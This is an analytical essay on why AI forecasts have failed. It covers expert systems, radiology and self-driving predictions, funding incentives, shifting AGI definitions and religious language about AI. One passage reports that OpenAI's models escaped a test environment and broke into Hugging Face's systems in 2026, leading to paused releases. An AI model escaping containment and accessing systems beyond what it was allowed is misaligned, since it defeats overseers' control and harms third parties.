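John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed R1, an expert system, for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers ordered computers as long lists of components, and R1 checked each order, added missing parts and worked out how everything fitted together. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont used 100 expert systems that together saved an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each. R1 was therefore unusually valuable, and its savings were a poor guide to what a typical company could expect.

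Enthusiasts expected such systems to spread well beyond factories. A 1984 Fortune article described their hope that medical specialists would pool their knowledge in a program better than any doctor. In 1981 Japan had announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. It aimed to develop machines that could carry out huge numbers of logical inferences in parallel, and its planners hoped people could talk to them in ordinary language. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

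Muehlhauser finds that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful products for narrow tasks, not about machines with human-level intelligence. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power and having little to do with expert systems. The 1982 Fortune article that described the combinatorial explosion opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but he suspects this was just a hook for readers. His conclusion fits companies like Digital and DuPont well, but it fits the Fifth Generation project less well because the project's goals went far beyond configuring computers, though they did not extend to a machine that could do any work a person can.

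Expert systems met many of the narrow promises, but they were expensive to keep up to date. If a rule adds controller A to every order for a disk drive, and the company starts selling a drive that needs controller B, a programmer has to write an exception, then find every other rule that reserves space or power for controller A. A system with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs of rules that might affect each other. Most don't, but somebody has to know which ones do. R1 grew to thousands of rules, and Digital needed staff to revise them constantly as its products changed. A demonstration can't show how much work this takes, because the rules are up to date on the day it is given.

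Rules also fail in cases their authors didn't foresee. A human specialist who meets an unfamiliar fault can use general knowledge, but an expert system has only what people wrote down. Cyc, an American project that began in 1984, tried to supply the missing common sense by hand. Communications of the ACM calls it the most ambitious project of the decade and says that it "served mostly to highlight the limitations of symbolic AI".

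At a 1984 meeting in Austin, Texas, a panel discussed the "deep unease" among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of the discussion, lists R1's designer among the speakers. The moderator was Drew McDermott, who had criticized wishful names for programs eight years earlier. He worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster, and he urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. His warning was accurate, but the industry was still growing, from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. The Conversation dates the start of the winter to 1987, so the decline and the boom evidently overlapped.

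The Fifth Generation project's planned ten years ended in 1992. It had built working parallel computers and trained many researchers, but its machines could not hold a conversation and almost nobody bought them. Ordinary computers had become so much faster and cheaper that few customers wanted special hardware for logic. People can now talk to computers in ordinary language, as the planners had hoped, but the programs that allow this are neural networks trained on text, not systems of logical rules. Hand-written rules remain common in software for tasks such as calculating tax, where the law supplies the rules.

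### Radiology

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs using 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, the network missed the correct label about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. Over the next few years, such networks improved quickly, and researchers began to train them on medical images.

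At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

By 2021 deep learning could match specialists at some well-defined tasks, such as finding signs of one disease in one type of scan. But no system could do all of a radiologist's work, which includes noticing whatever is wrong, comparing the scan with earlier ones, taking the patient's history into account and discussing the result with other doctors. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

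Even in that narrower sense, the forecast did not justify the advice about training. American doctors who began radiology training in 2016 generally finished in about 2021 and entered a profession short of staff. If software makes each scan quicker to read, hospitals may order more scans, and somebody still has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. In 2025, American programmes offered a record number of radiology training places.

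Software has nevertheless become useful in radiology. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than standard screening and required 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. The software selected which scans needed two radiologists instead of one and marked suspicious areas, but at least one radiologist still read every scan. Hinton's forecast may have been right about some kinds of image, but it was wrong about the profession, since hospitals in 2026 still employ radiologists and train new ones, many of whom work with such software.

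### Self-driving cars

By August 2012 Google's test cars had driven more than 300,000 miles under computer control, with a person ready to take over. This was impressive evidence that computers could drive in ordinary conditions, but it did not show what would happen without that person. Over the next few years, several company leaders set dates for achieving much more than this.

| Speaker | Year | Forecast | Date due | Position on that date |
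|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Selected families in Phoenix could ride in cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, with a safety driver on board |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla had not made the trip |
| Mark Fields, head of Ford | 2016 | Ford cars without steering wheels or pedals carry paying passengers | 2021 | Ford had no such service, and its self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
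| John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft | 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People drove nearly all of them, and Lyft had sold its self-driving division |

Brin came closest, and on a generous reading he was right, since he promised only that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology. The other three were clearly wrong, and Musk was wrong again in his forecast for 2020. Driving is hard to automate fully because rare situations matter so much. A system that handles 99.9 per cent of situations correctly will still fail often if it meets thousands of them a day. Each remaining kind of failure is also rarer than the last, so engineers have fewer examples to learn from.

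In 2026 Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks argues that this still falls short of the original meaning of "self-driving", which was a car with no driver, either on board or remote. The Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* reports his main evidence. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked junctions. The cars sometimes send requests to Waymo staff to confirm what to do at a dark traffic light, and the staff could not keep up with the surge in requests. Waymo also pays people to deal with stranded cars, for example when a passenger has left a door open.

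Waymo replied that its staff can choose between possible routes for a car but cannot drive it remotely. If so, the cars drive themselves even by Brooks's definition, because advice about a route is different from steering. Brooks has a stronger point about cost and scale. A service that needs people on call for unusual situations will spread more slowly than one that needs only cars. Waymo's cars have fully met Brin's forecast, though some years late, but are still far from meeting Zimmer's.

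### Which methods survived

Dostert and Rosenblatt both described abilities that computers acquired about half a century later, but only Rosenblatt had the right type of method. Georgetown's codes contributed almost nothing to modern translation. Rosenblatt's idea of adjusting the strength of connections in response to examples is still central to the field, although it needed more layers, a better training procedure and far more computing power. An observer in the 1960s could not easily have told the two methods apart, because both had worked on small problems and stalled on larger ones. By 1970, American funders had largely lost interest in both.

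Expert systems followed a different course, because R1 was a real product that saved money from the start. People wrongly expected that other companies could copy it cheaply, or that enough rules would add up to general competence. Forecasts about deep learning in radiology and self-driving cars were off by years, but nobody had to abandon the method. Networks for reading scans and software for driving kept improving after the deadlines passed.

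In each case, the demonstration left out work that people were doing or would have to do later. Garvin, the Georgetown linguist, chose the sentences and wrote codes to suit them, and programmers at Digital kept revising R1's rules. Radiologists handled everything in a scan that a program had not been trained to detect, and safety drivers took over when a car got into difficulty. Someone had to give Rosenblatt's perceptron the correct answer for each training image, though he hoped a later version would form its own categories. Forecasters who committed the first-step fallacy in these fields usually counted what the machine had done and gave too little weight to the human work that remained.

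## How funding, publicity and loose definitions sustain promises

Forecasters can overlook the human work behind a demonstration by honest mistake. But researchers and companies also gained from large promises, because they competed for money and attention with others who made such promises.

### From a large goal to a larger promise

A large goal attracts money that a modest one does not. Suppose two teams each ask an investor for $10 million. One offers a scheduling program that has an even chance of working and would be worth $50 million if it did, or $25 million on average. The other promises a machine worth $100 billion. Even if the investor thinks it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, it is worth $100 million on average, so the investor can sensibly back the second team while expecting it to fail.

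A funded team then has to show progress towards the goal that attracted the money. If it promises less in its next grant application, it appears to be failing, so each promise has to at least match the last. Cautious forecasts also lose to bolder ones unless funders can check which are right. Even when forecasters disagree honestly, funders who choose the most hopeful will tend to fund people who are too optimistic.

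Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, recalled in a 1982 Fortune article quoted by Muehlhauser that when funding was hard to get, AI researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Money was coming back by then, and he worried that a fad would raise romantic expectations and end in disappointment again. This is one participant's memory, and Muehlhauser did not investigate how funding had responded to hype and pessimism.

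Winston blamed scarce money, but Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, blames plentiful money given in expectation of a quick return. Borrowing the term "novelty trap" from the social scientist Steve Rayner, she argues that researchers in this position exaggerate the speed and originality of their work and play down safety and reliability problems. One of her examples is the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a standard image-recognition test to get better results for its marketing. Both explanations can be right, since teams compete for money whether the total is small or large.

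Thais puts private investment in AI in 2022 at about $93.5 billion, 18 times the 2013 figure. In February 2026 OpenAI alone announced $110 billion of new investment (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026), including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Both companies supply OpenAI with computing power, so they stand to get some of the money back as sales. But OpenAI justified the investment by present demand, including more than nine million paying business users, so the funding did not depend only on hopes of AGI.

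Publicity adds to the pressure. Thais objects that DeepMind's researchers described a Go program as "superhuman" and as working "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had designed it. "Superhuman" was accurate for Go, and "without human knowledge" was true of the training examples, but a reader could easily take the second phrase to mean much more. Reporters also gain from bold claims, as the disputed Life article of 1970 showed.

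Exaggeration may harm people who did not exaggerate. When funders lost patience after the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, cautious researchers lost support too.

### Expectations that coordinate people

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts affect people in the present, whether or not they come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking at the future instead of looking into it. They ask how people use claims about the future to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty. Their main case is transplanting animal organs and tissues into people. Promises matter especially in such fields because researchers have few finished products to show. Brown and Michael also cite Harro van Lente, who compares a technological promise to an unwritten contract that can attract attention, guide work and justify decisions.

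Japan's Fifth Generation project raised fears of Japanese dominance that helped persuade the Reagan administration to start its Strategic Computing Initiative, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies. The programme cost a billion dollars and, in the institute's view, failed even by its own aims. Japan's forecast had therefore influenced American public spending years before anyone could know whether it would come true.

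*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which analyses essays about AGI, explains that a promise can also help to make itself true by attracting the investment, talent and legitimacy needed to fulfil it. This has probably happened with neural networks, since the belief that larger ones would work better persuaded companies to pay for the computers that trained them. But money and talented people were not enough for the Fifth Generation project to fulfil its promises. Brown and Michael likewise warn that a promise may fail because materials do not behave as expected or the public is not impressed.

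### Definitions that move

Broad promises are easier to defend than narrow ones. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilization that are too vague and distant to check now. He argues that such promises sustain investment for longer than ordinary hype does. Simon's undated claim about "a visible future" fits this description well, but a forecast for a specific year does not, unless the forecaster can later redefine its terms.

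In the Los Angeles Times, Brooks accuses technology promoters of changing the meaning of "self-driving". Waymo's cars may satisfy the original meaning, but Tesla clearly changed it by selling a system called "Full Self-Driving" to owners who still had to watch the road.

The definition of AGI has changed more. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts with OpenAI's 2018 charter and its test of "most economically valuable work". Fortune (2025) paraphrased this as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, which leaves out manual work. Less than a year later, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), also in Fortune, gave the definition as doing all economically valuable work at least as well as a person. A system could meet the 2025 definition and still be far from meeting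 the 2026 one.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, also made AGI a term in their contracts. The table draws on Willison's history and the companies' announcements (Microsoft, 2025; Microsoft, 2026).

| Date | What depended on AGI | How the parties would settle whether it had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI would decide |
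| 2023, according to a press report | The same rights | OpenAI's systems would have to be able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but not its access to models and products, which would last until 2032 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel of experts would verify it |
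| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms: Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue until 2030 | They no longer need to |

The reported profit test was easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measured profit rather than what a system could do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising, and nobody took this to mean that its systems were AGI.

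The April announcement does not mention AGI and says only that OpenAI's payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder both read the new terms as ending the AGI clause, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that the panel had also been dropped.

These changes altered the incentives around declaring AGI. As long as OpenAI alone could declare it, the company had leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. The panel would have tested any declaration. Since April 2026, a declaration has had no known effect on the contract and has needed nobody's approval. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra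 debuts*, 2026).

When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this answer as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman made the claim about four months after it stopped having legal consequences, which fits Siegler's view. But OpenAI had also just released a more capable model, so the timing alone can't show whether the contractual change or the new model prompted him.

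### Whose interests imminent AGI serves

The AI Now Institute argues that belief in imminent AGI helps AI companies. It keeps investors paying for ever larger systems, which favours the few firms that already control the necessary computers and data. It also makes AI seem inevitable, on the reasoning that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will, and this gives governments an excuse not to regulate. The promise of large future benefits can then be used to justify present harm. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concerns about AI's energy use on the grounds that people are not organized to solve climate change anyway. The institute also argues that nurses, teachers and others with practical knowledge lose influence over how AI is used in their work.

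This account of who benefits is plausible, but the institute overstates what companies claim. It writes that AI firms "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", yet the most specific claim it quotes is "as little as two years". It also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That is evidence against scaling as a route to AGI, but some of those researchers may have expected a new method to succeed soon.

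The institute adds that warnings about AGI have the same effect as promises, because they too describe AI systems as extremely powerful. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who feared AGI wanted to slow its development, but gave the companies "essentially free publicity" by insisting that it was near. Their warnings carried extra weight in Washington, he says, because they were "nominally independent" of those companies. He thinks they helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation. In his view, this contributed to the American defence secretary's aggressive response when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control.

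Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" responsible, and he gives no evidence that the warnings influenced the defence secretary. The companies were also promoting their products, and officials could try them. Marcus approvingly quotes another writer, Casey Mock, who calls the forecasts of these "doomers" almost uniformly wrong and says they spent years warning about AI systems that do things their creators didn't intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident of this kind. According to Axios, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is little evidence of when AGI will arrive, but it shows that at least one of the warnings was not just hype.

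### Testing the incentive account

An incentive can explain why someone makes a claim without showing that the claim is false. Suppose a company has a 90 per cent chance of announcing that AGI is near, whether or not it is. A listener then learns nothing from the announcement about whether AGI is near. Suppose an independent forecaster has a 60 per cent chance of saying the same thing if it is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. A listener who had put the chance that AGI is near at 20 per cent should raise it to about 43 per cent after hearing the forecaster say so. The company's incentive is therefore a reason to ignore its announcement and look for other evidence, but not to believe the opposite.

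Financial interest doesn't explain all the failed forecasts. Turing and Good had no AI company to promote, and the researchers who answered the 1972 survey had little to gain from choosing an early date, yet many chose dates that proved too early. A financial interest also doesn't always make people optimistic. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and now works for another robot maker, but he has published sceptical forecasts since 2018 and checks them every year. He admits that even these were a little too optimistic overall.

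Forecasters without a financial stake may still influence one another. Muehlhauser sorted a collection of 65 published forecasts and found that 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s and another 23 from one series of interviews. Agreement among members of the same circle is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies making the largest investments in AI often make the boldest forecasts, so the two are not independent evidence. Investment may still seem better evidence than words, since a company that spends its own money loses it if it is wrong. Sarma and colleagues call this "skin in the game", and note that annual spending on AI infrastructure is over a hundred times greater than in an earlier investment cycle. But a company may spend heavily because it fears falling behind, even if it doubts that AGI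 is close.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies also appeared to act against their commercial interests. OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety tests and safeguards after the Hugging Face incident. It paused some training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in September. According to the Wall Street Journal, it then shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed.

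These acts can be read as costly signals, meaning acts that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean them. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models the week Astra was released, so a company that holds back a model risks losing customers to its rivals. On this reading, OpenAI's delays are better evidence of real concern than anything it says about safety. But the concern was about what these particular models might do. A model can be dangerously good at breaking into computers without being able to do most human work, so the delays are only weak evidence that OpenAI believed AGI was close.

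The pauses can also be read as publicity. A company that says its product is too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful it is, as the AI Now Institute and Marcus had argued about earlier warnings. OpenAI followed the delay of Astra with a briefing about the "AGI era". It first released the model to a limited group and presented this partly as a safety measure. A spokesperson told Forlini that the limited release would also give the company time to add computing capacity for a very large model.

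Publicity doesn't explain the whole episode well, because a break-in at another company is an embarrassing and legally risky way to advertise. It better explains the calls to slow down, which cost little unless somebody acts on them and could protect the leading companies from competitors. The two-week pause was also fairly cheap, but shelving a finished model could cost OpenAI much more, depending on how long it keeps the model off the market while rivals sell similar ones.

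## Religious and mystical language about AI

People have made many religious or mystical remarks about AI since the 1950s. Greg Brockman, for example, described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Critics make three complaints about such remarks, often without distinguishing them. The first is that people in AI use religious words. The second is that their forecasts have the structure of a prophecy, in which a few people foresee an imminent break in history followed by salvation or ruin. The third, and most serious, is that belief in AI persists when predicted dates prove wrong, as religious faith may.

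Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a speaker can use religious words as a joke and an engineer can make a prophecy without using any. Only the complaint about failed dates concerns how people treat evidence.

### Religious words

The verse from Genesis in Simon and Newell's 1958 article is a joke about authorship and proves nothing about their beliefs. Simon gave the talk, but both men had done the work, so they cited a precedent in a footnote: "The voice is Jacob's voice, but the hands are the hands of Esau."

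In his 1950 paper, Turing used religious language to answer the objection that only humans can think because God gives immortal souls only to them. He replied that engineers who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. Both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". He added that theological arguments did not much impress him.

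Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), proposed in his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) to use "limited analogies" from machines to shed a little light on religion. In the Book of Job, for example, God plays a game with the Devil for Job's soul. Since the Devil is God's creature, Wiener asked whether a creator can play a real game against something he has made. Wiener's small working example was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which improved with experience. He called the inventor of such a machine a "limited creator".

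Wiener also complained about false superlatives. He thought that "omnipotence" and "omniscience" express reverence and are only loose ways of asserting very great power and knowledge. He was writing about God, but the criticism applies equally to "superintelligence" when a speaker doesn't say what the machine could do. *Cybernetics (God and Golem)*, a 2012 blog review, reports that he criticized people he called "gadget worshippers". In a passage that Brain Pickings reproduces, he compared leaving a decision to a machine with leaving it to "an inexorable magic". In both cases, people have to ask the right questions in advance without fully understanding how the answer is reached.

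Adrienne Rich's 1961 poem "Artificial Intelligence" is openly sarcastic. It is dedicated "To GPS", which stands for the General Problem Solver, as Brooks explains in *A Prophetic Poem about Artificial Intelligence Written in 1961*. Rich seems to have read about the program with some care, since her notes to the poem quote Simon at length, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taste*. The speaker loses to the machine at chess, though in reality a ten-year-old beginner had beaten the GPS designers' chess program the year before. She addresses the machine as "Your Artificiality", a parody of titles such as "Your Holiness", and ends by pitying it because people will one day force-feed it human literature and make it write poems.

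Dreyfus, a critic, used "alchemy" as an insult, but some insiders also used religious words, often when looking back. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck described the pioneers' belief that chess held the key to intelligence as "faith". That belief resembled faith in that it went beyond the evidence, but it could be tested. It failed in 1997, when a machine that could do little else beat the world champion. McCorduck had also written that AI began with an ancient wish "to forge the gods", as her interviewer recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Pamela McCorduck*.

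From the late 1980s, some enthusiasts described their own hopes in religious terms. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and in a later documentary he answered "not yet" to the question of whether God exists. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who put the term AGI on a book cover, expected in 2010 that people would develop "future magic", according to Globaia.

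Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, went furthest. He founded a church, Way of the Future, whose official papers gave its purpose as promoting a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence". He evidently meant "Godhead" literally. He closed the church in 2020 and gave its funds of about $175,000 to a civil rights charity, then announced a revival in 2023. The church never attracted many of his colleagues, so it is better evidence of his own views than of those of AI researchers in general.

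Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. Will Douglas Heaven's *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025) places the chants at team meetings but reports them as hearsay. The Atlantic had described one at the company's 2022 holiday party, and also wrote that Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy of a badly behaved AI at a company retreat. These rituals sound religious, but sales teams and sports clubs chant too. Sutskever gave MIT Technology Review a worldly reason for his work on controlling AI, saying "I'm doing it for my own self-interest."

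### The structure of a prophecy

A forecast can resemble a prophecy without using religious words. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, dated 1965 by Muehlhauser) began: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." According to Gizmodo, writers who quote Good on the intelligence explosion almost always omit this sentence. In it, Good promised salvation and made it urgent, but he did not claim special insight, and any reader could examine his argument that such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still.

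In a 1951 radio broadcast that Heaven quotes, Turing said he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage to take control, but he did not say when.

Most early overpromises about AI lack this religious structure. Simon's four predictions of 1957 included that a computer would become chess champion and prove a new theorem. Leon Dostert promised translations, and the buyers of expert systems expected lower costs. People made these forecasts and missed their dates without hoping for salvation or fearing ruin, so religious longing can't be the general explanation for overpromising in AI.

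In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and McCorduck urged Americans to match Japan's computer project. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a hostile review for The New York Review of Books, quoting their warning that intellectuals who stayed indifferent to computers would be "stranded in a quaint museum of the intellect". They foresaw "the end, the wimpish end, of the American century" if America did nothing. The promised rewards included a robot that would never tire of an old person's stories. Tohru Moto-oka, who headed the Japanese project, promised that "distortions in values will be eliminated".

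Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, proposed a way to survive death in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon would measure a thin layer of a patient's brain, simulate it on a computer, check that the simulation behaved the same way, and then remove the layer. It would repeat this until the skull was empty and the patient's mind was running on the machine. Alongside this promise of life after the body, the book included a calculation that readers can check. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about ten trillion operations a second, and he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. The fastest ones had passed it by about 2002, so his hardware forecast was too cautious. If he thought that speed would soon be enough, he was wrong, since the supercomputers of 2010 could not do what people do.

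The table compares these forecasts with two later ones.

| Forecast | Imminent break | Salvation or ruin | A few who see it coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not by 2000 | Human survival depends on it | No such claim |
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | A computer revolution, with Japan's machines due within about ten years | Comfort and knowledge, or the end of the American century | Computer specialists, but not most intellectuals |
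| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence within fifty years | People live on as software, and robots become humanity's heirs | No such claim |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity, in 2045 | Radically longer lives | People who understand exponential growth |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher, 2024 | AGI, plausibly by 2027 | Enormous power for whichever country leads | "Perhaps a few hundred people" |

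The heads of AI companies have spoken of both salvation and ruin. Heaven quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on "an era of maximum human flourishing" in which people colonize the galaxy. Yet in 2023 Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. According to a reviewer for Lawfare, earlier writers such as Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly hoped that people would use AI to turn whole galaxies into resources, or feared that AI would turn people into resources.

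### What scholars make of the resemblance

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that the connection between technology and religion was literal. He traced it to the ninth century, when some Christian thinkers began to treat the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost. He followed the idea through Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI. He thought engineers were still pursuing transcendence, and that this distracted them from ordinary human needs.

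Noble's argument works best where engineers were openly religious. It is harder to apply to AI, because several of the field's founders, including Minsky and McCarthy, were atheists. Noble could reply that people absorb hopes from a religious culture without sharing its beliefs. That may be true, but it is very hard to test, since both believers and atheists would count as evidence for it.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), looking for features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others. The ancient writers felt out of place in a corrupt world, expected a new one to replace it, and believed that people would enter it in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil were similarly dissatisfied with the limits of the body and expected minds to continue in better bodies made of software.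 Geraci also argued that these books brought AI researchers prestige and funding. His parallels are close, but they come from a handful of writers addressing the public, and the idea of purified bodies rarely appears in research papers or surveys of AI researchers.

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied religious language about AI among the general public. In a 2020 article, she examined tweets by people who called themselves "blessed by the algorithm", for example because a platform had shown their posts to a large audience. She argued that such phrases reveal an implicitly religious way of thinking about AI, and that they are evidence against the idea that technology steadily makes societies less religious. Some of these people were surely joking, but social media users, like people who pray, do depend on a power that they can't see or question. This dependence concerns how people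 live with software now and has no bearing on when anyone will build AGI.

Heaven compares belief in AGI to conspiracy theories rather than to established religions. He thinks a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointments, a better future that believers can reach by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world, and he finds all three in AGI. Because nobody agrees on what AGI is, critics have no fixed definition to argue against, and because it doesn't exist yet, nobody can show that it never will. Goertzel, who doubts that language models contain even "sparks" of AGI, told him that "you can't prove it's not true".

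Jeremy Cohen of McMaster University, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, supplied several of Heaven's parallels. He first studied People Unlimited, an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong. "The general consensus was that every death was a suicide," Cohen told MIT Technology Review. He sees similar magical thinking in popular ideas about AGI, along with an interest in hidden truths. He also compares the transformation expected from AGI with the one expected by the New Age movement of the 1970s and 1980s, whose followers thought humanity was about to enter an era of higher consciousness.

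Heaven qualifies the comparison, conceding that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy theory and saying he does not mean to dismiss the "often jaw-dropping results" that believers have achieved. These results are an important difference, because People Unlimited had no partial progress toward immortality to show visitors, while AI researchers can point to programs that do many things people once thought only humans could do. Heaven is also unfair to Aschenbrenner, whose 165-page essay he describes as asking readers to feel the truth without "cold, hard facts". Aschenbrenner based his forecast on growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and gave figures for both. The extrapolation may be wrong, but readers can use those figures to dispute it.

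Some warnings that came true also had the structure of a prophecy. In 1939 Leo Szilard and a few other physicists feared that a new kind of bomb could soon be possible, that Germany might build it first, and that almost nobody in government understood the danger. Six years later, American atomic bombs destroyed two cities. Many prophecies of doom have failed, so this structure is a reason to ask for good evidence. But Szilard had good evidence, and dismissing him for sounding like a prophet would have been a serious mistake.

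### Belief after a failed date

The claim that failed prophecies strengthen belief owes much of its fame to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and several paid observers joined her group under false pretences. They reported that when no flood came, the believers became more convinced and began trying to recruit others. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict and look for ways to reduce it.

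In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Thomas Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives to argue that this account is false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had sought converts before the date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, sent out two press releases about the flood and lost his university post for pressing his beliefs on others. After the date, Martin took back her prophecy and the group broke up.

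The researchers had also interfered a good deal. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and prompted Martin to write the message explaining that God had called off the flood. Kelly also points out a contradiction between the published accounts. The 1956 book reported that 33 people attended the group's meetings in Michigan and that only eight of them were heavily committed. A year later, Festinger wrote that a group of 25 to 30 people had "believed completely".

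Later studies also went against Festinger. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions did not lead to more recruiting, and in some cases reduced it. Other scholars still hold that many religious groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that they have mostly studied the survivors, because groups that collapse leave less evidence. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes, in a passage reproduced on the blog SocraticGadfly (2025), that not everyone thinks Kelly has completely overturned the original research. Even if Kelly has overstated the deception, Festinger's study is now too weak to support a general rule about believers, let alone engineers.

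The history of AI only partly supports the idea that disappointment strengthens belief. Some people kept their faith, and Simon still called his predictions "highly successful" in 1998. But most funders and many researchers lost confidence after the failures of the 1960s and 1980s. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI and later co-founded DeepMind, recalled that talking about it in the early 2000s put a person "on the lunatic fringe", and that people at conferences still rolled their eyes in 2010. Belief spread again when programs improved. Goertzel told MIT Technology Review that AGI "genuinely started to seem more plausible" to researchers when they tried GPT-4 in 2023.

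Heaven's own example is from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts. They pushed back their dates for AGI instead of concluding that it was out of reach, or at least out of reach of language models. A senior executive at an AI company gave a more cynical account, which makes the predictions sound more like a recruitment strategy than a faith or a forecast. The executive said that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were further off, companies could not recruit people from high-paying finance firms, and if it were almost here, there would be no point.

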